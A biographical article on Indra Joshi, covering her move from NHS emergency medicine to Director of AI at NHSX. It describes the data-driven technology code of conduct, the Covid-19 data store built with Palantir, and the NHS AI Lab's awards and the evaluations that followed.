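# Indra Joshi: a career from NHS emergency medicine to Director of AI at NHSX and after

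## Medical training, early jobs and the move into digital health, up to 2019

Indra Joshi is a British doctor who moved from emergency medicine into digital health policy. She became Director of AI at NHSX and led the NHS AI Lab, the national programme to speed the safe adoption of AI in health and care, until 31 March 2022. She then joined the American software company Palantir.

NHS England, the national body that runs the health service in England, employed Joshi in her digital health jobs. *Artificial Intelligence* (Joshi and Morley, 2019) describes NHSX as a joint unit that brought together teams from the health department, NHS England and NHS Improvement to lead digital policy. NHSX launched in July 2019, and NHS England later absorbed it. NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, assesses treatments and technologies for the NHS. NHS England has since announced a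 reshaping with the health department that could cut the national centre by around half (NHS England, 2025).

### Emergency medicine, disability benefits and a start-up

Joshi took her medical degree at University College London, according to The Org's undated career profile *Indra Joshi*, and trained in emergency medicine in London. Her fullest account of why she left hospital work is in Upliift's *In conversation with Dr Indra Joshi* (2025), an interview with an investor in healthcare software on whose advisory board she sits. She told Upliift that she loved the emergency department, "blood, guts, all of it", but came to see how hard it was to make a lasting change from inside one hospital department. She grew curious about where such changes come from.

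Four years earlier she had given the medical journal EMJ (2021) a slightly different explanation. She put technology first, saying she had always been interested in how it might improve health. Emergency work had shown her who the health system's different users are, which helped when she moved into policy, as did being able to navigate its acronyms. The two accounts are broadly compatible, though she gave both long after the event.

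Joshi "trained as an emergency medicine doctor", as she told Upliift, but how far that training went is less clear than some event biographies suggest. Convenzis' *Indra Joshi*, a speaker biography, calls her an "emergency medicine specialist". NHS England's *Posts by Dr Indra Joshi*, which is otherwise almost the same text, has "emergency medic", as does *Joshi, Indra*, from the European health conference EHFG. In its formal British sense, a "specialist" is a doctor on the General Medical Council's Specialist Register, who has usually finished several years of higher training. None of these accounts mentions the register or a completed specialist programme, so there isn't enough evidence to call her a specialist in that sense.

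Curious about change, Joshi first went to the Department for Work and Pensions, the ministry that pays benefits, as a senior medical adviser. The department was then rolling out reforms to disability benefits, of which she names two. Personal Independence Payment began to replace an older disability allowance for working-age adults in 2013, and the Work Capability Assessment tests how far illness or disability limits a person's ability to work. She says she helped to implement complicated changes and learned how large systems adapt. Disabled people's organisations criticised both assessments for years. In her account, she does not mention this criticism or say which parts of the work were hers.

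From there she went to a start-up that sold prescriptions and test kits remotely, before such services were common. It grew from 12 people to more than 70 while she was there. Joshi does not name the start-up, but it was probably Zava, an online doctor service that does this kind of business. The Org lists her as a former Deputy Medical Director at Zava, though neither she nor The Org connects that job to the start-up.

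Joshi says that at the start-up she found a market "devoid of regulations or standards". That is a little strong, since a doctor who prescribes over the internet answers to the General Medical Council like any other doctor. But NHS buyers had few agreed tests to apply to the digital products themselves, and Joshi told Upliift that the experience made her want to go back into government and help write some. She then skips to the NHS AI Lab in her account, leaving out the years at NHS England in which she did most of her early work on standards.

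### NHS England and Empower the Person

Joshi's own account suggests that she started at NHS England in 2017. In the weeks before NHSX launched on 1 July 2019, she told the Health Foundation, a health charity, that she had been at NHS England "over the last two years", working on standards and evidence for digital health and AI. She may have arrived in 2016 as a clinical adviser on digital urgent and emergency care, which would fit her account if she counted only the period when standards were her main job.

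Urgent care was an early test of whether the NHS could move a service online and still reach the people who most needed it. People in England call 111 when they need medical help quickly but their lives are not in danger. Users of the online version answer questions about their symptoms and are then directed to a suitable service. NHS England was still extending it across the country in June 2018, when PMLive's *30 Women Leaders in UK Healthcare (part 3)* included Joshi.

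By then she was clinical lead for Empower the Person, NHS England's portfolio of digital services for patients and the public. It aimed to let people do more for themselves, such as booking an appointment online or managing a long-term condition with an app or wearable device. Speaking to PMLive, Joshi highlighted free wi-fi on NHS sites, available to 40 million people, and the NHS.uk information website, which had 50 million visits a month. The NHS App came out of the same portfolio. Large teams in several organisations built these services, and the figures describe the programme's reach rather than Joshi's own work. According to NHS England's biography, she focused on evidence, data, digital health standards and AI policy.

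Her job title in that 2018 profile already included "AI", but she spent much of the interview playing it down. She said patients first had to be comfortable with the technology, sharing their data and giving consent. Many people who use the NHS have no mobile phone, she said, and a digital service has to include them. One example she liked was Olibot, a chatbot that explains to children what will happen to them in hospital and during surgery.

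She still held this view a year later, telling the Health Foundation that the NHS was offering a "digital first" option, not a "digital only" one. She said automation was most useful for dull, repetitive work behind the scenes, giving the example of radiology, where staff spend a lot of time measuring things such as the size of a nodule. King's College Hospital was already using software to identify parts of the foetus and take measurements in maternity ultrasound scans. But she saw little point in "all this whizzy stuff" if hospitals lacked the hardware to run it. She did not expect machines to replace whole jobs, mainly because the NHS was already short of staff.

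### One HealthTech

Joshi's other commitment in these years was unpaid work for One HealthTech, a volunteer network that campaigns for women and other under-represented groups in health technology. It began as the British branch of HealthTech Women, which started in San Francisco in 2013. In 2016 the branch's managing director, Maxine Mackintosh, told Digital Health News that the founders were bored of being the only women at conferences. She dated the British launch to November 2015. In a later interview with Butkovic, in *WoW Woman in HealthTech*, she said the first event, a small London meet-up, was in December 2015. The British group later separated from the American one, amicably by her account, and became One HealthTech.

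Mackintosh named Louise Sinclair as her co-founder. Sinclair, who was then working with NHS England, led the northern branch that opened in Leeds in April 2016. One HealthTech's *Getting Involved Handbook* also names only Mackintosh and Sinclair as co-founders. Joshi seems to have joined in 2016. PMLive and NHS England both call her clinical director, EMJ calls her "Founding Ambassador", and a trustee biography, *Dr Indra Joshi*, calls her a "founding member". Each of those titles could be fair for someone who joined early and helped to build the network, but "co-founder" would be wrong.

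Making the network's case, Mackintosh told Butkovic that 77% of the NHS workforce was female, yet few women held technical, entrepreneurial or leadership jobs in health technology. One HealthTech's handbook says this affects products, because a narrow group of designers is more likely to produce inaccessible devices and biased data sets. Joshi told EMJ that developers need to train AI on data that represent the whole population, and that people from different backgrounds need to see others like themselves in senior posts. She complained more bluntly to PMLive about all-male conference panels, or "manels".

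One HealthTech mostly runs events. Local volunteers set up a "hub" in their city or region and decide what it needs, such as a breakfast talk, a journal club, a policy report or a curry night. The central team helps with publicity and speakers, introduces mentors to mentees and negotiates conference discounts. Sponsors provide most of the money, some of which goes into a fund for people who could not otherwise afford to take part. Mackintosh counted about 6,000 people across the British group's channels in 2016. In April 2026, as she stepped down after ten and a half years, One HealthTech said it reached more than 20,000 people and had held 60 events in the previous year. These totals include anyone loosely in touch with the network, and One HealthTech itself warns that activity does not equal impact.

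### The code of conduct

Back at NHS England, the gap that Joshi had noticed at the start-up was becoming a problem for the government. Companies were offering hospitals software that learned from patient data, but the NHS had no common statement of what it expected in return. On 5 September 2018 the health minister Lord O'Shaughnessy launched a first code of conduct for data-driven technology. The announcement, *New guidance to help NHS patients benefit from digital technology* (2018), set out four aims: a good deal for the NHS and taxpayers in partnerships with technology companies, a government role in guiding new products, clear rules on protecting patient data, and faster access to the best tools.

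The code had ten principles, and a revised version followed in February 2019. Joshi and Morley (2019) introduced the revision in a government blog post, *Ethics is our competitive advantage*. The post opens with an imagined scene from 2029, in which an algorithm takes seconds to compare a woman's mammogram with millions of NHS scans.

The company would start with the software's users and the setting they worked in, then define the result it wanted, such as earlier detection of cancer, and how the software would contribute to it. Three principles dealt with data. The company should use data only in line with the guidelines for the intended purpose, be open about which data it was using, and acknowledge the data's limitations. With mammograms, that might mean disclosing that most of the scans came from one ethnic group or one make of machine. Two more principles were technical. The company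 should use open standards, so that the product could exchange information with other systems, and make security part of the design.

Principle 7, the longest, was that suppliers should show what type of algorithm they were building, how they would examine the ethics of their data use, how they would validate performance and how the tool would fit into care. Under principle 8, they should provide evidence that the product worked and was worth the money, and under principle 10, they should define their commercial strategy. Joshi and Morley conceded that the NHS still had to get "much clearer" about what good practice looked like for principles 7 and 10, which covered how to check an algorithm and who would profit from NHS data.

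The first version of the code was also voluntary. Out-Law's *Code on data-driven health technologies developed in the UK* described it as a working document whose standards the government would look to enforce later. In response to the worry that a careless company could ignore it, Joshi and Morley made the argument in their title, that responsible developers have a competitive advantage, as does a country with enough of them. They also worried that heavy regulation could stop good products from appearing. They gave no evidence for the competitive advantage, which depends on NHS buyers being able to recognise responsible products and choosing them, and the code could not ensure that by itself.

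Sources differ on how much of the code was Joshi's work. The Org credits her with having developed it. Taylor Wessing's *New government code of conduct for data-driven technologies* (2018) named O'Shaughnessy as the author, perhaps only out of the habit of crediting ministers with their departments' documents. According to Clinical Services Journal's *New code of conduct announced for NHS AI systems*, industry, academics and patient groups all helped to draw it up. The firmest evidence is the February 2019 post, published under Joshi's and Morley's names, which refers to "our updated Code of Conduct" and says that as many people as possible had contributed to the revision. Joshi was therefore one of the officials responsible for the revised code and one of its two public advocates. Given the job she held, she probably also worked on the September 2018 draft, but this is undocumented. A guide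 to good practice replaced the code in 2021; Digital Health News reported that the NHS AI Lab, by then under Joshi's direction, led that work.

### NICE's evidence standards

Principle 8 told suppliers to produce evidence without telling them how much. NICE filled that in with NICE's *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* (2018), first published in December 2018, between the two versions of the code. The explanation in NICE's *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies user guide* is that the local NHS bodies that buy services struggled to judge digital products. Questions of data security and privacy were hard for non-specialists, so some useful products went unbought and decisions varied from place to place. The standards were meant to give buyers and developers the same yardstick. (NICE's current documents tie them to principle 11, because the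 2021 guide changed the numbering.)

The method was to classify a tool by what it does and then look up the evidence it needs. In the first edition, an app that delivered cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment, to people diagnosed with depression belonged in the highest tier because it treated a diagnosed condition. Its developer needed at least a high-quality study showing that users did better than people receiving ordinary care on relevant outcomes, such as symptoms of depression. The best-practice standard was a randomised controlled trial in a setting relevant to the British health system. An app that only gave advice on healthy eating needed far less evidence, chiefly proof that its information was accurate and up to date. Developers also had to supply economic evidence, at its simplest an estimate of the product's effect on the buyer's budget.

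This suited some products better than others. A trial of a therapy app remains informative because the app changes little from month to month, but software that keeps learning after its release may not behave next year as it did in the trial. NICE's *Tools and resources* lists that adaptiveness among the extra difficulties of machine learning, along with outputs that are hard to explain. The current edition of the framework also has separate standards for products that the NHS deploys while their developers are still gathering evidence.

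Joshi's contribution to the standards is harder to isolate than her contribution to the code. NICE wrote and published the standards. Joshi belonged to a wider group from the national health bodies that worked with NICE, Public Health England and MedCity, a London life sciences organisation. Standards and evidence were her stated focus at NHS England throughout the period, but calling her the framework's author would overstate her role.

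By the middle of 2019, suppliers had a code to follow and buyers had a way to grade evidence, but neither came with money to put good products into hospitals. Joshi told the Health Foundation that she next wanted to help the technologies spread, with "proper funding structures" behind them. She was about to do this at NHSX, where, she said, they were still figuring out titles and roles.

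## Joining NHSX, the 2019 AI report and the Covid-19 data store

### From clinical lead to Director of AI

Joshi kept her old title when she joined NHSX. *Evidence Standards and AI* (2019), her slides from that January, lists her as clinical lead for digital health and AI, and the Health Foundation still used that title in the summer. When NHSX (2019) announced the AI Lab on 8 August, it called her and her colleague Jess Morley its "AI leads".

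Joshi was head of digital health and AI by 1 November 2019, when she and Rhod Joyce, NHSX's head of partnerships, wrote a post about the NHS Apps Library, a catalogue of health apps that the NHS had checked. In the post, NHSX (2019) admitted that the central checks were cumbersome and could not keep up with the hundreds of products waiting. NHSX planned to write one open standard and let accredited outside assessors test products against it. It later put out a draft of the standard for comment until 22 April 2020.

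She became a director during the next three months. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Regulating AI in health and care* (2020), published on 12 February, lists her as "Director of AI, NHSX" at a meeting on 28 January. But her undated author page on the government's health technology blog, *Dr Indra Joshi*, has "Director of AI (acting)". Most likely she held the job temporarily at first and the list of attendees left out "acting". An official post of 28 March 2020 also calls her Director of AI, without "acting", though that doesn't settle when the job became permanent.

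### *How to get it right*

NHSX published its report *Artificial Intelligence: How to get it right* on 30 October 2019. (Wikipedia dates it to 2018, before NHSX existed.) The government had already promised £250 million for the AI Lab in August, so the report partly served to justify a decision already made. NHSX's launch post, *The NHS Artificial Intelligence Lab* (2019), says the research led to the conclusion that the Lab is essential. NHSX was about to run the Lab, so it was unlikely to find it unnecessary. The report is more useful for its contributors' findings on AI in the NHS.

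Joshi and Morley edited the 2019 AI report, with a note at the front that it was the collective effort of many people. Joshi is also a named author of the introduction, the sections on the code of conduct, evidence and explaining algorithms, and the chapter on international work. Other people wrote the survey and the chapters on adoption and the workforce.

The survey chapter, by Morley and four others, combined a questionnaire with a separate search. The questionnaire ran for four weeks in May and June 2019 and covered 112 products. The NIHR Innovation Observatory, a research centre that looks for new health technologies, searched publications, clinical trials and market authorisations around the world. Joshi and Morley reported that it had found 132 AI products for diagnosis or screening, covering 70 conditions. Ninety of them matched NHS priorities, and 45 of those had permission to be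 sold in Europe. A chart in the same chapter shows 137 products and 40 with permission, with no explanation of the difference.

Much of the activity was in reading medical images, such as mammograms and head scans. Scans make good training material because they are already digital and in a standard format, while many health records are neither. Only a third of the British developers thought their products would be ready for use at scale within a year.

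About half of the developers surveyed said they had sought ethical approval at the start of their work. Almost a third were either not following the code of conduct or not sure whether they were, and the main reason they gave was that they had never heard of it. This is a problem for Joshi and Morley's earlier argument that responsible developers have a competitive advantage, since the code could hardly help companies that did not know it existed. Most developers also did not know the commercial terms on which they had obtained their data.

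According to the web edition, 81% of developers said they had checked their data for bias, 14% said they had not and 17% were unsure. Those figures add up to 112, the number of products in the survey, so they are almost certainly counts mislabelled as percentages. The self-reported share that had checked would then be about 72%.

### Governance, safety and adoption

The main argument on governance was that developers need both law and ethics. Regulation defines what a company may do with patient data or an algorithm, but a lawful product can still be a bad idea. The ethical questions are meant to identify such products before they reach patients.

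Eleonora Harwich and Claudia Martinez, who mapped the regulations for the report, drew on 40 interviews and three workshops. They found few faults in the rules themselves, but nobody was responsible for a product's whole route to the NHS, which was split among five regulators and four other public bodies. They also found a serious gap in that no regulator directly oversaw the quality of the data used to train algorithms, so nobody had the job of preventing bias.

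In January 2020, Joshi attended a meeting as Director of AI on how to regulate AI products in health care. Matthew Gould, NHSX's chief executive, had called together the heads of 12 organisations. They agreed that the medicines and devices regulator should deal with safety, the Health Research Authority with research, NICE with value, and the Care Quality Commission with how hospitals and other providers used the products. How to regulate software that keeps changing as it learns was still unresolved, and the Department of Health and Social Care left NHSX to draft a plan for it.

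Joshi and her co-authors turned the code's principle on algorithms into a series of safety steps. They asked developers to describe the algorithm and how it was trained, test it on data from elsewhere, and agree with NHSX how to keep auditing it after release. Developers would also trace its effects on related services. A diabetes tool, for example, could change the workload of heart and kidney clinics, because many of the same patients attend them. Developers would then explain the results in terms that clinicians and patients understood. These requests were sensible, but the standard data sets for outside testing did not yet exist, and following the guide was voluntary.

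There was also less evidence for AI than the number of products suggested. The report cites a review of more than 20,000 studies of diagnostic algorithms, of which only 82 compared an algorithm directly with health professionals. Only 14 of those 82 tested both on the same data from outside the original study. Even an accurate tool might not help. If it speeds up diagnosis but the hospital cannot treat more people, patients wait longer knowing that they are ill.

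For the chapter on adoption, the RSA, a charity that does social research, interviewed 12 people who developed, bought or used such technology. They thought clinicians would take up AI if patients accepted it, the evidence was good and respected colleagues championed it. The RSA suggested starting with back-office work. One promising example was CogStack, software that searches clinical records, at King's College Hospital and the South London and Maudsley Hospital. In a fracture clinic, it raised the share of cases with accurately recorded procedures from about 10% to 30% within a month. The hospitals' team valued this improvement at £1.26 million of activity a year. This is a large gain in record-keeping, but it doesn't show that patients did better.

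The workforce chapter set out training needs beyond operating the tools. Staff at every level needed to be able to judge whether AI suited a problem, and NHS analysts needed to understand how it compared with ordinary statistics.

From all this the report drew six tasks for the AI Lab:

- speed up the adoption of AI that already works, such as image recognition in cancer screening
- encourage AI that helps to run services, for example by predicting how many beds a hospital will need
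- create places to test whether products are safe and effective
- train NHS staff to use AI
- inspect algorithms that the NHS already uses or that companies are developing for it
- pay for research into tools that help people apply ethics and regulation

The Lab was therefore supposed to promote AI products and inspect them too, two jobs that governments often give to separate bodies.

### Building the Covid-19 data store

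Joshi had been a director for a few months at most when she took on a different job in the pandemic. In March 2020 officials had to decide where to send ventilators, staff and patients, but much of their information was in separate organisations' spreadsheets, which soon went out of date. Gould, Joshi and Tang explained in *The power of data in a pandemic* (2020), the official post of 28 March, that the government had commissioned NHS England, NHS Improvement and NHSX to bring this information together. They named Joshi and Ming Tang, the director of data and analytics at NHS England and NHS Improvement, as the team's leaders. The post is good evidence that Joshi jointly led the project, although it doesn't specify how she and Tang divided the work.

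The first step was to collect the data, most of which came from sources that public bodies already had, including calls and online enquiries to the 111 service and Covid-19 test results from Public Health England. According to Williams (2020), in *Secret data and the future of public health*, the store was drawing on 1,000 data sources a day by May, including anonymised test results and patient information.

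These data went into a store that NHS technical teams had built on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, with the company's support. The store put everything in one secure place but did not make the data consistent. Two hospitals might, for instance, count a critical care bed differently or send their figures in different formats.

Palantir's Foundry software then combined the sources, removed errors and put the data into a consistent form, so that national totals and hospital figures measured the same thing. It also powered the screens that officials used. Amazon Web Services supplied some of the infrastructure, and Faculty, a London AI company that already worked with NHSX, built dashboards, models and simulations for central government. The NHS was still considering whether hospitals should use Google's office software to send in figures on beds and emergency departments.

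The dashboards showed how many general and critical care beds were occupied, how long people were waiting in emergency departments, and how long Covid-19 patients stayed in hospital. Officials could look at the whole country or narrow the view down to a single hospital. If hospitals in one area were filling up, officials could send equipment there or direct patients elsewhere. Little of this needed AI, apart from Faculty's modelling, and the hard part was getting consistent figures quickly.

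NHS England and NHS Improvement were the data's "controllers", the term in data protection law for those who decide why and how to use personal data. Palantir was a "processor", which handles data on a controller's instructions. Gould and colleagues wrote that Palantir could not pass the data on or use them for any wider purpose without NHS England's permission. Anyone else who wanted access had to apply through a single process run by the NHS bodies and NHSX.

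### Attending SAGE

In the same week, Joshi began to appear in the records of SAGE, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, which advises the government in a crisis. The *Addendum to nineteenth SAGE meeting on Covid-19, 26th March 2020* (2020) lists her among the "observers and government officials", separately from the scientific experts. The *Addendum to twenty-first SAGE meeting on Covid-19, 31st March 2020* (2020) lists her in the same category.

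She may have attended a meeting before the one on 26 March. The *Addendum to eighteenth SAGE meeting on Covid-19, 23rd March 2020* (2020) does not list her, but all three documents include a warning that the secretariat did not record observers and officials consistently.

The government first published the names of SAGE participants on 4 May 2020, according to *Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE)* (2020), and Joshi was on the list. She had been at meetings at least five weeks earlier. The *List of participants of SAGE and related sub-groups* (2022) still includes "Dr Indra Joshi, NHSx". Its introduction describes the people listed as having given input as experts at one or more meetings, and the list leaves out officials who only attended.

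She may have given expert input at another meeting, or whoever compiled the list may have applied the definition loosely. "SAGE participant" is a fair description of her, but "scientific adviser to SAGE" would need better evidence, because both meeting records that name her list her among the officials.

### Privacy objections and the contracts

The data store drew objections almost at once, mostly about Palantir. The company had received some of its early funding from the CIA, and its American contracts covered predictive policing, the surveillance of migrants and battlefield software. Lovell (2022) recalled in *Former NHSX director of AI Indra Joshi joins Palantir Technologies* that privacy groups had asked whether such a company should be involved with NHS records.

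Gould, Joshi and Tang had tried to address such worries in the March post. They promised to follow data protection law, collect only relevant information and publish as much of the data and computer code as they could. The data would "only be used for Covid-19 and not for any other purpose". They would close the store when the outbreak was contained, and the contracts required the companies to destroy the data or return it to the NHS.

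These were substantial safeguards, but outsiders could not verify them while the contracts were secret. The post ruled out the use of identifiable patient data in the Google tools, which the NHS had not yet adopted, but gave no equally clear assurance about Foundry.

Another worry was that emergency arrangements would become permanent. Understanding Patient Data's *Data in the time of Covid 19* (2020) warned in June that norms set during the crisis "could be with us for a long time". The group, which explains the uses of health records to the public, did not oppose data sharing. Natalie Banner, from the group, had written a section of Joshi and Morley's AI report and noted in it that the public was especially concerned about commercial companies. Other contributors to that report had said it was essential to be open about any use of data.

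The government released the contracts in June 2020, after openDemocracy, a news website, and Foxglove, a group that brings legal cases about technology, sent letters demanding them. The March post describes the suppliers as organisations that "we have chosen", but Joshi's own role in choosing them or negotiating their terms is undocumented.

In December 2020 Palantir won a two-year deal worth £23.5 million. Early in 2021 Foxglove brought a lawsuit over the deal on openDemocracy's behalf, arguing that NHS England had not carried out a new data protection impact assessment, a formal study of the risks to people's privacy, before agreeing to a longer and wider role for the company. The AI report had recommended doing such an assessment while a project was still at the concept stage.

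The case ended without a ruling on whether the deal was lawful. In March 2021 the government committed not to extend Palantir's work beyond Covid-19 without consulting the public, and openDemocracy claimed victory.

A year later Palantir was working on waiting lists for planned hospital treatment under the data store contract. Lovell reported that Foundry had begun to reach 30 hospital trusts in March 2022, after a pilot at Chelsea and Westminster. Scheduling operations was very different from tracking the virus, although officials could reasonably say that the pandemic had lengthened the waiting lists. Joshi had promised to close the project, but it was still growing when she left the NHS that month.

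## Directing the NHS AI Lab, 2020 to 2022, and what evaluators later found

Joshi worked on the Covid-19 data store as an emergency job, but her main job was to set up the NHS AI Lab. The health department, DHSC (2021), dates the start of that programme to 1 July 2020, almost a year after the government announced it.

By February 2021, Joshi told EMJ, new AI products were arriving faster than regulators and policymakers could deal with them, so useful tools risked getting stuck. She said developers needed a clear path from a finished product to its use in a hospital. She also described a "wider agenda around trust and understanding", because patients and clinicians would not be comfortable with tools that nobody had explained to them.

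She hoped the Lab's work with regulators would clear the bottleneck and that its grant scheme, the AI Award, would guide developers along the path. She had less to offer on trust, calling for clear guidance and communication but leaving open who should teach clinicians and patients about AI.

Joshi also said that AI should support health workers, not replace them. In 2019 her main reason had been that the NHS was short of staff, but now she talked about giving staff more time and energy for human contact with patients.

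### The AI Award

More than half of the Lab's promised money was for the AI Award. The health secretary, Matt Hancock, launched it with £140 million on 28 January 2020 (*£140m AI award to fast-track innovation launched by health secretary*, Digital Health News, 2020). Joshi's Lab paid for the Award but shared control of it. The Accelerated Access Collaborative, a partnership that tries to get new treatments and devices into the NHS sooner, ran it with NHSX and the National Institute for Health Research, a public research funder.

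NHS England divided the Award into four phases, according to how much evidence a product already had:

- Phase 1 paid for designing and training the AI and checking that the idea was feasible. Winners got up to £150,000 for six to 12 months.
- Phase 2 paid for further development and for clinical validation.
- Phase 3 paid for the first use of the product in real care.
- Phase 4 paid for use at several sites, with an independent evaluation.

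A company that succeeded in phase 1 could bid for phase 2 if money was left, according to NHS England's *AI in Health and Care Award winners*. This was the closest thing the NHS had to the clear path Joshi wanted, although it ended with an evaluation rather than a contract to supply hospitals.

NHS England's *NHS begins new search for AI tools to save lives* reports over 500 applications in the first round. The 42 winning projects shared more than £50 million. Hancock announced the winners on 8 September 2020. They included a phone app for detecting early kidney disease, a wearable patch that monitors the heart and a system for finding prostate cancer in tissue samples. In the second round, which finished by June 2021, NHS England gave £36 million to 38 projects chosen from 366 applicants.

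Those two rounds account for 80 of the Award's eventual 86 projects, so nearly all of its portfolio dates from Joshi's time. The third round opened in June 2021, but the last awards came in 2023, after she had left.

### Brainomix: from award to hospital

Brainomix, an Oxford company, was one of the first-round winners. Its software, the e-Stroke Suite, addresses the need to treat strokes quickly. Most strokes happen when a clot blocks an artery in the brain. Doctors can try to dissolve the clot with a drug or, in some patients, pull it out through a thin tube (mechanical thrombectomy). Both treatments work best early, and many hospitals cannot do thrombectomy, so someone has to read the brain scan quickly and decide whether to transfer the patient.

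The software interprets the scan and helps doctors choose a treatment, according to NHS England's *Round 1 AI in Health and Care Awards*. It also lets doctors in different hospitals look at the same images. The Royal Berkshire trust was already using it. With the grant, Brainomix (2020) planned to install it across several British stroke networks and measure its effect on care.

In her EMJ interview, Joshi cited the e-Stroke Suite as an example of AI that directly improves patient care. She praised it for helping to interpret scans and for letting doctors share information in real time, which avoids delays. By June 2021 NHS England was crediting the first round of the Award with benefiting more than 17,000 stroke patients. That figure shows how quickly stroke software had spread, but not how many of those patients were treated differently or recovered better because of it.

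The product is hard to evaluate because it combines the two functions that Joshi praised. If patients do better, the reason may be the AI, or it may be the image sharing, which lets a specialist elsewhere see the scan. NHS England describes this difficulty with an unnamed stroke product that closely resembles Brainomix's. The evaluators used qualitative research to separate the two effects.

### The chest imaging database and the Lab's smaller programmes

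When the 2019 AI report came out, developers had no standard data sets for testing their algorithms. During the pandemic, NHSX created one, the National Covid-19 Chest Imaging Database, which gathered X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans from hospital patients across the country so that developers could build tools for treating severe infection.

Joshi told EMJ that the database had inspired her team to look into a permanent national imaging platform. She was also considering data platforms that represented the whole population, where developers could check their models. She admitted that such data were often hard to get. The chest database could not supply them by itself, because people in hospital with Covid-19 did not represent the whole population.

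The imaging work later shifted towards purchasing. DHSC's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form and Order Schedules)* (2024), the contract for evaluating the Lab, describes the imaging programme's purpose as giving hospitals an easy way to buy and use the best imaging AI. The contract does not mention a national collection of scans.

The Skunkworks team ("skunkworks" is engineers' slang for a group that works outside an organisation's usual procedures) ran small, fast projects to build proofs of concept. These were rough versions that tested whether an idea worked, for the NHS to turn into proper products later. The team had completed 20 projects when the programme closed in 2022, the year Joshi left.

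The plan for the regulators was a single service for advice and approval, better monitoring of products after release, and guidance on what a good AI service looks like. This was a response to the split responsibilities that the 2019 report had described. NHS England now refers people with questions to an AI and Digital Regulations Service. But the bottleneck Joshi had identified remained after she left. A review for NHS England between October 2022 and March 2023 found that evaluators, companies and NICE still sometimes disagreed over basic points, such as whether software that made clinical administration more efficient was a medical device.

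The Lab's ethics programme focused on the risk that AI would widen health inequalities. It worked on algorithmic impact assessments with one of its partners, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches how data and AI affect society. In these assessments, a developer sets out whom a system might harm, and how, before it goes into use.

The Lab was also drafting a national strategy for AI in health and care, though DHSC's contract does not list this among the Lab's programmes. In 2025 the Lab's evaluators were still asking for a long-term plan that could survive a change of leaders.

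Some biographies of Joshi mention over 100 AI technologies. The 86 awards and 20 Skunkworks projects add up to 106, or exactly 100 if only the first two rounds of awards are counted. The claim is therefore roughly right for the Lab as a whole, if a proof of concept counts as a technology, but slightly too high for Joshi's own period.

### What happened to the £250 million

The Lab never had £250 million to spend. In June 2024, Digital Health News' *DHSC slashes investment in NHS AI Lab by £111m* (2024) reported that the Lab's budget had fallen to £139 million, but official project data show that most of that reduction happened years earlier.

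In March 2021 DHSC put the Lab's whole-life cost at £185.5 million, £64.5 million less than originally announced. It described this cost as "as planned", so the lower figure was probably already in the programme's approved business case. DHSC did not explain the difference, but the original announcement may have included spending outside the programme. The Lab was rated Amber/Green at the time, the second best of five ratings, and DHSC was extending its schedule from three years to four so that it could finish the planned work.

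Two years later the whole-life cost was £160 million. DHSC (2025) attributes the reduction to a spending review, the process in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets. It does not specify which one, but the government held a full review in October 2021, so ministers probably made this cut while Joshi was still in charge. The fall to £139 million came after she left.

Arden & GEM's *Independently evaluating the impact of the NHS AI Lab* gives the figure as £143.5 million and also attributes it to a spending review. Arden & GEM, an NHS support unit, worked on the evaluation with the University of Edinburgh. But *Independent evaluation highlights impact and future potential of NHS AI Lab*, from the Usher Institute, the university department that led the evaluation, gives £170 million.

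The AI Award's budget shrank less. By the summer of 2021 its £140 million had to last four years instead of three, according to Oxford AHSN, a regional body that helps the NHS adopt new products. NHS England later reduced the total to "more than £113 million". In March 2024 the health minister Stephenson told Parliament that the Award had allocated £123 million to 86 technologies (*Health Services*, 2024). DHSC's evaluation contract, from the same spring, lists the £123 million as committed and just over £102 million of it as invested. Much of the disagreement between sources may therefore arise because some figures are for money promised and others are for money paid.

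The cuts fell mostly on the parts of the Lab outside the Award. At the announcement, the Award had £140 million and everything else had £110 million. On Digital Health News's figures for 2024, £113 million of the remaining £139 million was for the Award, which left £26 million for everything else. The Award had lost about a fifth of its money and the rest of the Lab about three quarters. The rest of the Lab included the work on regulation and ethics, which addressed two of the three problems that Joshi had named to EMJ.

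### Testing the products

Phase 4 products were the closest to general use, so the NHS most needed good evidence about them. Independent teams evaluated 13 of them, all from the first two rounds. They examined eight areas, including safety, accuracy, value for money and how well each product suited the hospitals using it.

NHS England found that only two of the 13 evaluations were designed as randomised controlled trials. Both randomly assigned sites to use the software or not. The other 11 compared results before and after a site started using the software. Differences in those results could also reflect changes in staffing, the season or the way doctors treat a disease. Some teams tried to allow for this by following a similar site that did not have the software.

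There were practical reasons for avoiding trials. Some hospitals had installed the software before the Award, so it was too late to assign them at random, and some projects did not want to wait. Companies also update AI software often, but a trial works best if the product stays the same. NHS England concluded that before-and-after studies suited AI better and recommended them for future programmes.

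That defence is reasonable but incomplete. The Award's managers appointed the evaluators only after choosing the winners, when the companies had already decided on their sites and timetables. NHS England accepts that this sometimes ruled out a randomised design. The order of events was a choice, made for the first two rounds during Joshi's tenure, though no source attributes it to her personally.

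The independent checks were still useful. Some evaluators measured a different accuracy from the one the company had reported, and in one study radiologists noticed that the software struggled to find lung nodules next to a blood vessel. Joshi wanted products to work for the whole population, but the teams did not consistently check whether results differed between groups of patients. NHS England suggests that future programmes make inequality a separate area of evaluation.

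The results have also done little for public trust, because few people can read them. Stephenson told Parliament that the NHS does not publish the projects' evaluations, although it uses them in policy and purchasing decisions.

Use of the funded technologies did spread. In April 2025 another health minister, Smyth (2025), in *NHS*, said that they had been live in 40% of England's acute hospital trusts. That figure may include trusts that stopped using a product when the grant ran out. Stavropoulou and Patil (2026), in *Beyond the pilot phase*, interviewed 18 people from 11 companies that had received money from two national schemes for AI in the NHS. The companies valued the chance to run a pilot and show early success. But they said that there was little national coordination afterwards, and that the evaluations had not produced the evidence other hospitals wanted before buying. The companies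 have a commercial interest, but NHS England's account of the evaluations supports their point about evidence.

### The Edinburgh evaluation

In March 2024, DHSC's project data still put the Lab's monetary benefits at zero, because nobody had yet calculated them. That month, University of Edinburgh researchers led by the social scientist Kathrin Cresswell began an independent evaluation of the whole Lab. They worked until December and published their report on 29 April 2025.

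The team carried out 85 interviews, read 1,021 documents and observed 12 meetings and workshops. The interviewees included 22 people from NHS England, 15 academics, 14 suppliers and six former Lab staff. Nearly all of this evidence concerned work already done.

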